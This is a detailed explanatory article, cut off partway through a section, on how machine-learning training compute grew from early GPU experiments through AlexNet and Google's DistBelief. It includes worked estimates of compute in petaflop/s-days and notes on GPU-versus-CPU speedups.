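# How machine-learning training runs grew from single GPUs before 2012 to architecture search in 2017

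## Measuring training compute, and the four periods from before 2012 to 2017

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a machine-learning model. Until about 2012, it grew roughly in step with the speed of chips. Over the next five years, the compute used in the largest published experiments grew more than 300,000-fold. That increase is measured from AlexNet, an image-recognition network that a University of Toronto group trained on two graphics cards, to AlphaGo Zero, a Go-playing program from Google's laboratory DeepMind. These estimates come from *AI and compute* (2018), a post by Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez of the AI company OpenAI, and a later addendum on the decades before 2012. *AI and compute* divides the years up to 2017 into four periods, which differ mainly in how many chips researchers could use for a single result.

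### What a training run computes

A neural network is a chain of layers, each made up of simple units called neurons. A neuron multiplies each of its inputs by an adjustable number called a weight, adds up the products and applies a simple non-linear function to the sum. With three inputs, its output is f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃). AlexNet, the network that Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton (2012) described in *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, takes in an image and produces a probability for each possible label. Almost all of its arithmetic consists of multiply-adds, each of which multiplies two numbers and adds the product to a running total. Sze, Chen and colleagues (2017) report in their tutorial *Efficient Processing of Deep Neural Networks* that AlexNet has 61 million weights and performs 724 million multiply-adds per image.

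Training is the search for weights that give the right outputs. It repeats three steps:

1. In the forward pass, the computer runs some examples through the layers and compares the outputs with the correct answers. The result is a single number, the loss, which is large when the outputs are far off.
2. In the backward pass, it works from the last layer to the first and computes the gradient, which is, for every weight, the rate at which the loss would change if that weight changed a little. The method, backpropagation, is an application of the chain rule of calculus.
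3. In the update, every weight w moves a small distance against its gradient: w becomes w − α·∂L/∂w, where L is the loss and α, the learning rate, sets the size of the step.

The examples used in one update form a batch, and their number is the batch size. The procedure is called stochastic gradient descent (SGD) because each update uses only a few examples from the training set. One pass through the whole set is an epoch. AlexNet's training set, from the ImageNet image-recognition contest, had 1.2 million labelled images in 1,000 categories. Training went through the set about 90 times, for a total of about 108 million forward and backward passes on single images.

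### GPUs and the units of compute

A floating-point operation (FLOP) is one addition or multiplication of two numbers in the format computers use for fractions. The number of FLOP measures an amount of work, and the number per second (FLOP/s) measures speed. A teraflop per second (TFLOP/s) is 10¹² FLOP/s, and a petaflop per second is 10¹⁵ FLOP/s.

A central processor (CPU) has a few powerful cores. A graphics processing unit (GPU), designed to draw images for video games, has hundreds or thousands of simple cores that carry out the same instruction on different numbers at once. This suits neural networks, because the weighted sums within a layer do not depend on one another and software can compute them all as one large matrix multiplication. AlexNet's cards were GTX 580s, with 512 cores each. Each core can do one multiply-add, or two FLOP, per clock tick, and the clock ticks 1.544 billion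 times per second, so each card's rated speed is 512 × 2 × 1.544 billion, or 1.58 TFLOP/s.

No training run reaches the chip's rated speed, mostly because moving data to and from memory takes time. Every multiply-add requires three memory reads and one write. Sze and colleagues calculated that if all of these went to the main memory outside the chip, AlexNet would need nearly 3 billion memory accesses to process a single image. Large batches help because the chip can fetch a weight once and use it for many examples. The share of the rated speed that a run achieves is called its utilisation.

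Several chips can train one network in two ways. In data parallelism, each chip holds a copy of the whole network and processes different examples. The chips then combine their gradients so that every copy makes the same update. In model parallelism, each chip holds only part of the network, and all the chips process the same examples, passing intermediate results to one another. Both methods take time to exchange data over the links between chips, called the interconnect, and the chips have to wait if it is slow.

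OpenAI measured total training compute in petaflop/s-days. One petaflop/s-day is the work done by a machine that runs at 10¹⁵ operations per second for a day. Like the kilowatt-hour, it is a rate multiplied by a time. A day has 86,400 seconds, so the unit equals 8.64 × 10¹⁹ operations, which the post rounds to 10²⁰. About 630 GTX 580 cards running at full rated speed would take a day to do one petaflop/s-day of work.

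Three conventions of the post affect comparisons with other sources. It gives every addition and multiplication the same weight whatever the numerical precision, and it leaves out ensembles, in which researchers train several networks separately and average their answers. It also counts a multiply-add as two operations. Hardware makers' speed ratings usually do the same, but some counting software treats a multiply-add as one operation because the hardware performs it as a single instruction. Epoch AI, a research organisation that keeps a database of training-compute estimates, warns about this confusion in *Estimating training compute of deep learning models*. Hernandez later changed conventions himself. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) counts each multiply-add once and arrives at 266 × 10¹⁵ FLOP for training AlexNet, little more than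 half of the 2018 figure for practically the same computation. The paper's table labels the number as teraflop/s-days, but its inputs multiply out to units of 10¹⁵ FLOP.

### Two ways to estimate the compute of a past experiment

Few papers from the period report their training compute, so OpenAI reconstructed it using two methods and checked one against the other where the papers gave enough detail.

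The first is to count the operations:

training compute = multiply-adds per forward pass × 2 × 3 × number of examples × number of epochs

The 2 converts multiply-adds into FLOP. The 3 accounts for the backward pass, which takes about twice as many FLOP as the forward pass. In a layer with N inputs, M outputs and a batch of B examples, the forward pass multiplies every input by M weights, which takes 2NMB FLOP. The backward pass computes one gradient for the layer's weights, to update them, and another for its inputs, to continue to the layer before. Each gradient is a matrix multiplication that also takes 2NMB FLOP, so the two passes together take three times as many FLOP as the forward pass alone.

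The ratio is approximate. The first layer has no layer before it, so it skips the second of the two backward computations and its ratio is one to one. The update adds about 2NM FLOP regardless of batch size, so it matters little when batches are large. Marius Hobbhahn and Jaime Sevilla of Epoch AI found that the ratio of backward to forward operations can lie between 1 and 3, but is close to 2 for deep networks with large batches. Their measurements agreed, although they had to correct errors by hand in the output of the program that counted the operations. *Learning both Weights and Connections for Efficient Neural Networks* (2015) lists AlexNet's first layer at 211 million of the 1.5 billion FLOP in a forward pass. Leaving out that layer's second backward computation would lower the factor from 3 to about 2.86 and the total by 5%.

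The second method needs no knowledge of the network at all:

training compute = number of chips × rated speed × training time × utilisation

Papers often state the first three, but utilisation is usually a guess. OpenAI assumed 33% for GPUs and 17% for CPUs, based on its own experience, unless it had better information about a particular run. Later measurements suggest that the GPU figure was sensible, though perhaps a little low for small set-ups. Epoch AI measured utilisation between 30% and 75% for most networks on a single P100, a GPU from 2016. For large runs spread over many chips, *Estimation*, the guide to Epoch AI's database, gives a typical range of 30% to 50%.

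AlexNet allows both calculations. By counting operations, with 0.75 billion multiply-adds per image:

1.2 million images × 90 epochs × 0.75 billion × 2 × 3 ≈ 4.7 × 10¹⁷ FLOP = 0.0054 petaflop/s-days

By chip time, with the middle of the "five to six days" that the AlexNet paper reports:

2 GPUs × 1.58 TFLOP/s × 5.5 days × 0.33 ≈ 5.0 × 10¹⁷ FLOP = 0.0058 petaflop/s-days

The factors printed in the first line multiply to 4.9 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, or 0.0056 petaflop/s-days. Rounding probably explains the difference from the post's answer, since the exact count of 724 million multiply-adds reproduces it. Together, the two methods also imply that, if the count is right, the Toronto group's two cards ran at about 31% of their rated speed, very close to the 33% that OpenAI had assumed.

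The post contains four more cases with both calculations. All figures are in petaflop/s-days.

| System | Task | Counting operations | Chip time |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | Image recognition | 0.0054 | 0.0058 |
| Seq2Seq | Translation | 0.085 | 0.093 |
| VGG | Image recognition | 0.098 | 0.12 |
| Deep Speech 2 | Speech recognition | 0.30 | 0.25 |
| Neural Architecture Search | Designing image-recognition networks | 22 | 31 |

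The largest gap between the chip-time estimates and the counted figures is about 40%, well within OpenAI's target of being correct within a factor of 2 to 3. They agree this closely partly because OpenAI knew details of the individual runs. For Deep Speech 2, it assumed 50% utilisation. With the usual 33%, the chip-time estimate would fall to 0.16, about half the counted figure.

The estimate for Google's neural translation system is much less certain than the others on the chart. OpenAI had only chip time to work from, and it wanted a figure for the production model, which used 100 to 1,000 times as much data as the published experiment but went through it once instead of ten times. That implies 10 to 100 times as much compute. OpenAI used the geometric mean, about 32, and arrived at 79 petaflop/s-days. The multiplier could be off by a factor of 3 in either direction, before counting any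 error in the utilisation. Because the chart spans more than five powers of ten, this has little effect on the overall picture, but it makes the ranking of individual systems unreliable.

Both methods are still in use. Epoch AI prefers to count operations when a paper gives enough detail, and its highest confidence grade, "Confident", means within a factor of 3, about the same margin as in 2018. Under the European Union's AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP is now presumed to have "high-impact capabilities", which places extra duties on its provider (Erben, Negele and colleagues, *Training Compute Thresholds*, 2025). That threshold is about 116,000 petaflop/s-days, or some 21 million times the compute used to train AlexNet. An annex to the European Commission's guidelines on such models (2025) gives providers a hardware-based and an architecture-based way to estimate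 their training compute.

### Why compute per result

OpenAI charted the compute used to train a single model because it thought this number the most likely to track how capable the best models are, although the speed of the best GPU or the capacity of the largest data centre would have been easier to find. Data centre capacity is a poor guide because one training run may not be able to use all of it. A company may own ten thousand chips, but if a network trains no better on a thousand of them than on fifty, the rest can only do other work. Compute per model therefore depends on both the hardware and whether anyone knows how to divide one training run among many machines. The four periods largely reflect how far researchers could divide a run at the time.

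This choice leaves failed runs and trial experiments out of the totals. Epoch AI's *Compute trends across three eras of machine learning* (2022) follows the same practice, on the grounds that researchers seldom publish how much compute they used on the way to the final model. The post also applies its own definition loosely to Neural Architecture Search, a method for finding good network designs automatically. Its figure of 22 petaflop/s-days is the sum over 12,800 separate networks, each of which took about 0.0017 petaflop/s-days, less than a third of what AlexNet took. Whether the search counts as one large training run or thousands of small ones affects the last of the four periods.

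### The four periods

OpenAI introduced the division with the words "we can roughly see four distinct eras", and gave figures for only two of them.

| Period | Chips per result | Rated speed of a chip | Petaflop/s-days | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2012 | No figure | No figure | No figure | Machine-learning researchers seldom used GPUs |
| 2012 to 2014 | 1 to 8 GPUs | 1 to 2 TFLOP/s | 0.001 to 0.1 | Few groups had the infrastructure to train on many GPUs |
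| 2014 to 2016 | 10 to 100 GPUs | 5 to 10 TFLOP/s | 0.1 to 10 | Data parallelism brought diminishing returns |
| 2016 to 2017 | No figure | No figure | No figure | New methods and specialised chips raised the limits, at least for some applications |

The ranges fit the chip counts if a run lasts between a few days and a month. One GPU at 1 TFLOP/s and 33% utilisation needs three days to reach 0.001 petaflop/s-days, and a hundred GPUs at 10 TFLOP/s and the same utilisation need thirty days to reach 10. The post's worked examples took 4 to 30 days in both the early and later years. Compute rises a hundredfold from the upper end of the second period to the upper end of the third, mostly because runs used about twelve times as many GPUs, each five times as fast, and not because they lasted much longer.

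Independent evidence supports the boundary at 2012. According to Sze and colleagues, 4 entrants used GPUs in that year's ImageNet contest, which AlexNet won, and two years later 110 did, nearly all the entrants. The next boundary is less clear. VGG and Seq2Seq, both from 2014, ran on four and eight GPUs, which fits the second period, but those GPUs were rated at 5.1 and 3.5 TFLOP/s, well above that period's 1 to 2.

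OpenAI listed the developments that raised the limit on training compute in 2016 and 2017. Very large batches let more chips work on each update. Architecture search trains thousands of candidate networks that hardly need to communicate. In expert iteration, the approach behind AlphaGo Zero, a search procedure improves on the network's choices, the network learns from the search, and the cycle repeats. The hardware developments were faster interconnects and Google's tensor processing unit (TPU), a chip built for neural-network arithmetic. By OpenAI's estimates, an image-recognition network called Xception took 5 petaflop/s-days on 60 GPUs, while AlphaGo Zero took more than 300,000 times as much compute as AlexNet, which implies over 1,600 petaflop/s-days.

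All these ranges describe the upper edge of the field. OpenAI selected well-known results that "used a lot of compute for their time", but even these include DQN, a program that learned to play Atari video games, at 0.000027 petaflop/s-days, far below the range for its period. An appendix lists important work that needed little compute, including the June 2017 paper that introduced the Transformer, the network design used in later language models. Training it took 0.089 petaflop/s-days, which falls in the range for 2012 to 2014. *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, 2022) divides the history differently, into three eras, based on a larger set of 123 systems.

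## 2005 to 2011: the first neural networks trained on a graphics card

In the mid-2000s most machine learning ran on CPUs, partly because datasets and models were small enough for them. MNIST, the standard test of handwritten-digit recognition, has 60,000 training images and takes up less than 50 MB. *Large-scale Deep Unsupervised Learning using Graphics Processors* (Raina, Madhavan and Ng, 2009) gives the sizes of four recently published deep belief networks, a type of neural network popular at the time. Each had between 1.6 and 3.8 million weights.

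Researchers had few ways to train a much larger network. Cireşan, Meier and colleagues (2010), in *Deep Big Simple Neural Nets Excel on Handwritten Digit Recognition*, estimated that training a large network on MNIST could take weeks or months on an ordinary serial computer. Clusters lost too much time to communication between machines. The CPU's vector instructions, which process four numbers at once, could make the work at most four times faster. GPUs were cheap and fast, but until 2007 programmers could use them only by rewriting a calculation as drawing operations.

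### Training through graphics operations

*Using GPUs for Machine Learning Algorithms* (Steinkraus, Buck and Simard, 2005) described how to train a neural network on a graphics card. Dave Steinkraus and Patrice Simard worked at Microsoft Research, where training a handwriting recogniser could take three weeks or more. Ian Buck, from Stanford, had moved to the GPU maker Nvidia by the time the paper came out. At least one of them had worked with special-purpose machine-learning hardware, and they wrote that it "typically ends up in disaster" because it is expensive, poorly documented and obsolete within a few years. A high-end graphics card cost $200 to $500, and the next generation would run the same code faster. The idea was a little older than the paper, since their European patent application, *Système et méthode pour accélérer et optimiser le traitement des techniques d’apprentissage*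 (2005), claims priority from December 2003.

The group used pixel shaders, short programs that the card runs once for every pixel it draws. A shader can read numbers from several images in the card's memory, but it outputs only the four numbers that make up its own pixel's colour. To subtract one vector from another, they stored both as images and had the card draw a third image, in which every pixel was the difference between the matching pixels of the first two.

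A neuron's weighted sum was harder to compute. Shaders for different pixels cannot exchange results, so the card can run them in parallel and in any order, but no shader can keep a running total across pixels. The group therefore multiplied inputs by weights pixel by pixel in one pass and added the products in several more. Training a network with a single hidden layer (a layer between input and output) took about twenty different shaders.

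The link between the CPU and the card was another obstacle. It carried 1 GB per second towards the card and much less in the other direction, so the group kept the weights on the card and sent over only training images, 1,000 at a time. With N hidden neurons, each number sent to the card led to about 3N multiply-adds. The arithmetic took longer than the transfer only if the network had at least 300 hidden neurons.

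They compared an Nvidia GeForce 6800 Ultra with a 3 GHz Pentium 4 on MNIST. The table gives speedups relative to their basic CPU program. The third column is for the same CPU using Intel's tuned mathematics library.

| Hidden neurons | Basic CPU program, images per second | CPU with tuned library | GPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 500 | 2.1× | 1.3× |
| 600 | 165 | 2.2× | 2.3× |
| 1,000 | 89 | 2.2× | 3.3× |

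At best, the GPU ran 3.3 times as fast as the basic program but only 1.5 times as fast as the tuned library, which beat it on the smallest network. A rival card from ATI trained the largest network seven times as fast as the basic program, but the speedup was useless because the error rate was about twice as high as on the CPU. The card calculated with 24-bit numbers, and rounding partly wiped out the many tiny changes that training makes to each weight.

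A year later, *High Performance Convolutional Neural Networks for Document Processing* (Chellapilla, Puri and Simard, 2006) moved a different kind of network to the GPU. In a convolutional network, each neuron takes its input from a small patch of the image, and neurons at different positions share the same set of weights, called a filter. The layer computes one weighted sum for each position of the filter on the image. Chellapilla and colleagues "unrolled" this operation by copying every patch into a row of one large matrix, so that a single matrix multiplication applies all the filters at all positions. The program can then use matrix routines that specialists have already tuned, but the copies take extra memory because neighbouring patches overlap. A 5 × 5 filter has 625 positions on a 29 × 29 image, so 841 pixels become 15,625 numbers.

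Unrolling made the networks 2.4 to 3.0 times as fast on a CPU. The GPU version, again written with pixel shaders, was 3.1 to 4.1 times as fast as the original. As in 2005, much of the speedup that seemed to come from the graphics card could be achieved with better CPU code.

### CUDA and the memory of a graphics card

In 2007 Nvidia released CUDA, an extension of the C programming language for its GPUs. The programmer writes an ordinary function, and the card runs many copies of it in parallel, each as a separate thread. CUDA worked only on Nvidia's cards, but it freed programmers from having to express calculations as operations on triangles and pixels. It also let some threads exchange data, so a program could compute a weighted sum without a separate drawing pass for each stage of the addition.

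Raina and colleagues at Stanford explained how to fit machine learning to this system. Their card, a GeForce GTX 280, had 240 cores, 8 in each of its 30 multiprocessors. A CUDA program groups its threads into blocks, and the hardware assigns each block to a multiprocessor, whose cores run its threads. When one block is waiting for data, the multiprocessor switches to another that is ready, so a program with many independent blocks loses little time.

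The threads of a block share 16 KB of fast memory, called shared memory, and can wait for one another at chosen points. All threads can also use the card's global memory, which was 1 GB on the GTX 280. Global memory is about a tenth as fast as shared memory, and it reaches that speed only if accesses are coalesced, meaning that the first thread reads one address, the second reads the next, and so on. The hardware can then carry out the reads in parallel. If a matrix is stored row by row, threads can coalesce their reads along a row but not down a column.

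Moving data between the computer's main memory and the card is slower still. According to Raina and colleagues, multiplying two 1,000 × 1,000 matrices took about 20 milliseconds, with only 0.5% of that time spent on computation and the rest on transfer. Grouping the transfers for 25 such multiplications could raise the computation share to as much as 25%.

The printed figure of 0.5% cannot be right. The multiplication takes 2 × 10⁹ FLOP, so finishing it in 0.5% of 20 milliseconds, or 0.1 milliseconds, would require 20 TFLOP/s. The GTX 280 had 240 cores running at 1.3 GHz, which gives a rated speed of 0.62 TFLOP/s by the same calculation used for AlexNet's cards. Even at that speed, the multiplication would take about 3 milliseconds, or 16% of the total. The timer may have stopped too early, since a CUDA call can return before the card has finished its work. Transfer would still have taken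 most of the 20 milliseconds, so the advice that follows from the example holds.

The advice was to copy the weights into the graphics card's global memory at the start and leave them there until training ends. The training examples usually do not all fit, so the program copies them over occasionally, in the largest possible chunks. It then computes each update from a few of the examples already in memory, without any further transfer. A block of threads can work on one example, with each thread handling a single number in it.

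Memory also affected the design of the networks. In *Accelerating Large-scale Convolutional Neural Networks with Parallel Graphics Multiprocessors* (2009), Scherer and Behnke of the University of Bonn trained networks on images of up to 512 × 512 pixels. The output of one filter on such an image takes 1 MB, and the program must keep these outputs until the backward pass. At up to 10 MB per example, the card's 1 GB held only a few dozen examples at a time. Scherer and Behnke merged two kinds of layer into one to cut the memory for each filter's output by a factor of four. Their program also kept a narrow strip of the image in shared memory and used every pixel 128 times before replacing it.

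### Deep belief networks with up to 100 million weights

Raina and colleagues wanted to train deep belief networks with 100 million weights, more than 25 times the largest they had found in the literature. Such a network learns from unlabelled data, one layer at a time. Each layer is a restricted Boltzmann machine, in which a set of visible units x holds the data and a set of hidden units h learns to represent it. An update has four steps:

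1. Set the visible units to a training example and compute the probability that each hidden unit is on, which is the sigmoid (an S-shaped function with values between 0 and 1) of b + wᵀx, where w is the weight matrix and b holds one constant per hidden unit.
2. Draw on/off values for the hidden units from these probabilities, and use them to generate a reconstruction of the example.
3. Compute the hidden units again, this time from the reconstruction.
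4. Change each weight by η(⟨xᵢhⱼ⟩ for the data − ⟨xᵢhⱼ⟩ for the reconstruction), where η is the learning rate and ⟨ ⟩ is an average over the batch.

The last step strengthens patterns in the data and weakens those the network produces by itself. Each update starts from the weights left by the previous one, so the group did not expect to be able to simply divide the examples among many machines. But nearly all the arithmetic within an update is matrix multiplication, which a GPU can split among thousands of threads.

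The group used batches of 192 examples, small patches of natural photographs, and compared the GTX 280 with a dual-core 3.16 GHz CPU. The CPU program used Goto BLAS, the faster of two highly optimised libraries they had tried. These are the times for a million examples:

| Visible × hidden units | Weights | Dual-core CPU | GPU | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 576 × 1,024 | 0.6 million | 497 s | 38.6 s | 12.9 |
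| 1,024 × 4,096 | 4.2 million | 2,987 s | 184 s | 16.2 |
| 2,304 × 16,000 | 37 million | 93,586 s | 1,376 s | 68.0 |
| 4,096 × 11,008 | 45 million | 125,381 s | 1,726 s | 72.6 |

The largest model took 29 minutes on the GPU and almost 35 hours on the CPU. The researchers wanted to use tens of millions of examples, which would have taken weeks or months on the CPU for this one layer.

Based on these times, sending the weights to the card and back for every update would have nearly tripled the training time. The GPU made an update every 0.33 seconds. In the matrix example, 12 MB of data crossed the link in about 20 milliseconds, or roughly 0.6 GB per second. The 45 million weights take up 180 MB as 32-bit numbers, so at that rate the round trip would have added about 0.6 seconds to each update.

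Raina and colleagues attributed the higher speedups to the GPU, which can run more blocks at once when the matrices are large. Their times suggest that the CPU's slowdown contributed more. Between the second model and the third, the number of weights grew 8.8-fold and the GPU's time 7.5-fold, but the CPU's time grew 31-fold. If the CPU's time per weight had stayed the same, the speedup on the third model would have been about 19 instead of 68.

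The GPU gave smaller speedups for other algorithms. The group also built networks in which each set of hidden units receives input from only one patch of a larger image. The GPU trained these only about ten times as fast as the CPU, because the work consists of many small matrix products instead of a few large ones. With this design they could train a four-layer network with 96 million weights. The abstract reports that training time for a network of about this size fell from several weeks to around a day. For sparse coding, a method that describes each image as a combination of a few learned building blocks, the GPU was 5 to 15 times as fast as multithreaded Matlab code.

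### Digit and image recognition at IDSIA, 2010 and 2011

The Stanford experiments measured speed, while Cireşan and colleagues at IDSIA, an AI research institute in Lugano, used GPUs to reach lower error rates than anyone had published. Their 2010 network was a plain one, with every neuron connected to all neurons in the next layer, and they trained it with ordinary backpropagation. Many researchers doubted that this approach worked with many layers, and the best results on MNIST had come from more elaborate methods. The group suspected that such networks only needed more training. They slightly distorted all the training images at the start of every epoch, so the network rarely trained on the same image twice.

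Their best network had five hidden layers and 12.11 million weights, and trained for 114.5 hours on a GTX 280. It misclassified 35 of the 10,000 test digits, an error rate of 0.35%. The previous records were 0.39% and 0.40%. A smaller network, with 1.34 million weights and 23.4 hours of training, reached 0.49%. The GPU ran the forward and backward passes 40 times as fast as the CPU. At that ratio, the CPU would have needed about six months to train the largest network. A year later, in *Handwritten Digit Recognition with a Committee of Deep Neural Nets on GPUs*, Cireşan, Meier and colleagues (2011) combined several such networks and reduced the error rate to 0.31%.

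The 2010 paper concludes that hardware progress may matter more than algorithmic progress. MNIST alone is weak evidence for this, because the drop in error from 0.39% to 0.35% is only four digits out of 10,000 and could easily be chance. The more important finding is that plain backpropagation, given enough computation, could match methods designed to avoid its weaknesses.

Cireşan and colleagues reported more than 10¹⁵ weight updates for a trained network. At about six FLOP each, the total is at least 6 × 10¹⁵ FLOP, or 0.00007 petaflop/s-days, roughly an eightieth of what AlexNet used. At the highest rate they reported, 5 × 10⁹ weight updates per second, the card did about 0.03 TFLOP/s, or 5% of its rated speed. The main reason was probably their batch size of one. With 192 examples per update, Raina and colleagues reached about 42% utilisation on the same model of card, counting five matrix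 products per update. For runs like the IDSIA one, OpenAI's standard assumption of 33% utilisation would give a compute estimate several times too high.

In 2011 the group turned to convolutional networks. For *Flexible, High Performance Convolutional Neural Networks for Image Classification*, Cireşan, Meier and colleagues used a computer with two GTX 480s and two GTX 580s, the latter being the model of card on which AlexNet later trained. A technical report, *High-Performance Neural Networks for Visual Object Classification*, had made the results public in January of that year. On NORB, a set of stereo photographs of toys, the average error was 2.53%, against a previous best of 2.87%. On CIFAR-10, which has 60,000 small colour photographs in ten classes, it was 19.51%, against 20.40%. The CIFAR-10 result is more reliable because five networks with different starting weights varied by only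 about 0.2 percentage points, while single networks on NORB ranged from 1.72% to 3.69%.

One epoch on NORB took 35 minutes on a GPU and more than 35 hours on a CPU. Five epochs were enough, so a full training run took about three hours instead of a week. The group trained this network 100 times to measure how much the results varied, which would take about 12 days on one GPU and two years on the CPU. Across all their networks, the GPU was 10 to 60 times as fast as a compiler-optimised CPU program, with the smallest gains on small networks that fitted into the CPU's fast cache.

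### How much faster GPUs were

By 2010, published speedups for GPUs over CPUs ranged from 10 to 1,000 times across many kinds of software. Intel, which sold CPUs, disputed them in *Debunking the 100X GPU vs. CPU Myth* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2010). The paper compared tuned versions of 14 common computations on a GTX 280 GPU and a four-core Intel Core i7-960 CPU. These included matrix multiplication and convolution, which make up most of the work in a neural network. The GPU was 2.5 times as fast on average.

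TechSpot reported that Nvidia spokesman Andy Keane criticised Intel for testing a last-generation GPU, and that this GPU had still been up to 14 times as fast as the CPU on some computations. According to bit-tech's *GPUs 'only' 14 times faster than CPUs* (2010), the card dated from June 2008 and the CPU from October 2009. Keane's objection has some force, because Cireşan and colleagues found that their program ran two to three times as fast on a GTX 480 as on a GTX 285, a close relative of the card Intel tested. If other programs gained as much, a newer card might have raised Intel's average speedup to between 5 and 7.5, which is still far below 100.

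A Core i7-960 core can do eight FLOP per clock tick with vector instructions, so the chip's four cores at 3.2 GHz have a rated speed of 0.10 TFLOP/s, about a sixth of the GTX 280's. In a program limited by arithmetic, a speedup much larger than six therefore means that the CPU reached a smaller share of its rated speed than the GPU did. For example, Scherer and Behnke reported a speedup of 95 to 115 over a CPU version that used a single thread on a four-core chip. Spreading the work over all four cores could have reduced that speedup to between 24 and 29.

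The Stanford comparison was fairer, since it used both cores and a good library, but its speedups can also be checked against the processors' rated speeds. The GPU was rated at about 12 times the speed of the dual-core CPU, which was rated at about 0.05 TFLOP/s. That ratio is close to the speedup of 12.9 on the smallest model. On the largest model, the speedup was 73, and the CPU reached only about 7% of its rated speed. Better CPU code might have removed much of the difference between the two speedups.

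Intel's result is a good guide to what the chips could do after experts tuned both programs, but a weaker guide to the choice a research group faced in 2009. Raina and colleagues had already used the best CPU library they could find, and a million examples still took a day and a half. They could have hired a specialist to rewrite the CPU code or bought a graphics card. Even a true speedup of ten would have cut a two-month run to six days.

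### How common GPU training was before 2012

OpenAI wrote that using GPUs for machine learning was uncommon before 2012. Sevilla and colleagues wrote that training large models on GPUs was already common by 2010, and gave this as one reason for dating the start of the deep-learning era to 2010 instead of 2012. The two statements don't directly contradict each other, because the second is only about large models, not the whole field.

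As evidence, Sevilla and colleagues cited the work at Microsoft, Stanford and IDSIA, along with a 2008 paper on support-vector machines, a rival method to neural networks. These few papers, spread over six years, show that GPU training was possible and known, but not that it was common. The examples also fit poorly with the restriction to large models. Sevilla and colleagues listed three earlier models at least as large as AlexNet, from 2001, 2009 and 2010, but only the 2009 model, the Stanford deep belief network, appears among their examples of GPU training.

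Judging by papers from the time, the community was also small. In 2011, Cireşan and colleagues listed three earlier GPU implementations of convolutional networks, including Chellapilla's and one from Behnke's group in Bonn. Some of these groups were well equipped. By late 2009, Scherer and Behnke had two desktop machines with eight GPUs each. But even in the 2012 ImageNet contest, only four entrants used GPUs.

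Sevilla and colleagues had other grounds for choosing 2010, including the results on MNIST and a shift in opinion among speech recognition researchers. In 2009 Li Deng, Dong Yu and Geoffrey Hinton held a workshop on deep learning for speech, and by 2012 four leading speech laboratories had jointly published their view that it would bring major advances. Before AlexNet, another IDSIA network also beat every competitor that used traditional methods in a contest to recognise traffic signs. These are good evidence that deep learning was gaining ground before 2012, but weaker evidence that researchers were using GPUs, because a laboratory could be convinced of the method and still train on CPUs. The record better supports OpenAI's description of how many researchers used GPUs.

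## 2011 to 2013: a thousand CPU machines, and the GPU cluster that matched them

By 2011, GPUs gave large speedups, but only for networks that fit in the card's memory. A group at Google around the engineer Jeff Dean avoided this limit by spreading one network over hundreds of ordinary CPU servers. In 2013, a Stanford group repeated Google's best-known experiment on three machines with GPUs. Andrew Ng, who had worked on Stanford's 2009 deep belief networks, took part in both projects.

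### Why Google used CPUs

Dean, Corrado and colleagues gave the technical reason in *Large Scale Distributed Deep Networks* (2012). GPUs had made it practical to train networks of modest size, but they gave little speedup when a model did not fit in the card's memory, typically less than 6 GB, because the link to main memory was slow. Researchers often shrank the network or the data to avoid this, which worked well for speech recognition but less well for high-resolution images. A network with a billion weights needs 4 GB to store them as 32-bit numbers and another 4 GB for their gradients, so it would not have fitted on such a card.

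Google's choice of CPUs reflected the hardware it already owned as well as the memory limit. Dean later told the interviewer Dwarkesh Patel that Google had no GPUs in its data centres at the time. It had large numbers of CPU servers, and engineers who knew how to make them work together. Dean had tried both data parallelism and model parallelism on a 32-processor computer for his undergraduate thesis in 1990. He said in the Latent Space podcast episode *Owning the AI Pareto Frontier* that he revived some of those ideas when he started working on neural networks at Google in late 2011.

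### Dividing a network among machines

The group's software, DistBelief, combined the two kinds of parallelism. For model parallelism, the user wrote the forward and backward computation for the neurons and decided how to divide the network among machines. Each machine stored the weights for its part and spread the arithmetic over all its cores. DistBelief handled the communication, sending a neuron's output once to each machine that needed it, however many neurons there used it.

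The amount of traffic between machines depends on how the neurons connect. In a fully connected layer, every neuron takes input from all neurons in the layer below, so every machine needs the outputs of all the others. In a locally connected network, each neuron takes input only from a small patch of the layer below. If one machine holds the neurons for the left side of an image and another holds those for the middle, only neurons near the border need values from the other machine.

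Dean and colleagues measured how much faster a network trained as they divided it among more machines. Their fully connected speech-recognition network, with 42 million parameters (adjustable numbers), trained fastest on 8 machines, at 2.2 times the speed of one, and adding more machines slowed it down. Their largest image-recognition network, which was locally connected and had 1.7 billion parameters, trained a little over 12 times as fast on 81 machines as on one.

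The speech network got 28% of the ideal eightfold speedup on 8 machines, and the image network got about 15% of the ideal 81-fold speedup on 81. Dean and colleagues blamed most of the shortfall on machines running at uneven speeds, because all of them had to wait for the slowest at each step. In the speech network, communication also took up a growing share of the time as each machine's part of the network got smaller.

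### Parameter servers and stale gradients

Model parallelism alone could therefore keep only a limited number of machines busy. To use more, DistBelief trained several copies of the network at once, called replicas, each spread over its own group of machines. The replicas worked on different parts of the training data but shared one official set of weights, which DistBelief kept on a parameter server. This was a group of machines that each stored and updated a fraction of the weights, called a shard.

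The training method, Downpour SGD, has each replica repeat four steps:

1. Fetch the current weights from the parameter server.
2. Compute the gradient on a small batch of examples.
3. Send the gradient to the parameter server, which uses it to update the weights.
4. Continue with the next batch, without waiting for the other replicas.

Dividing the weights also divides the traffic, because each machine in a replica communicates only with the shards that hold weights for its part of the network. If 169 machines share a billion weights, each fetches about 24 MB per batch and sends back the same amount, instead of 4 GB each way. A replica can reduce traffic further by fetching and sending only every few batches, although Dean and colleagues did both for every batch in their experiments.

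Downpour SGD is asynchronous because its replicas do not wait for one another. In synchronous training, all replicas must finish before the weights change, so one slow or broken machine delays the whole run. In Downpour SGD, such a machine delays only its own replica, which is useful in a cluster of a thousand machines, where failures are common.

The drawback is that gradients are stale. If replicas A and B fetch the same weights and B finishes first, the server applies B's gradient and then A's, even though A computed its gradient for the old weights. If five replicas run at the same speed, a typical gradient is four updates out of date when it arrives. With 200 replicas, it is 199 updates out of date. The shards also run independently, so a replica may fetch some weights that include a recent update and others that do not.

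Dean and colleagues acknowledged that little theory supported this for neural networks, whose loss can have many separate valleys. They found that it worked anyway, especially with two additions. The first was to train a single replica for a while before starting the others, about ten hours in the speech experiments. The second was Adagrad, a method that gives each weight its own learning rate η:

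η = γ / √(sum of the squares of all past gradients for that weight)

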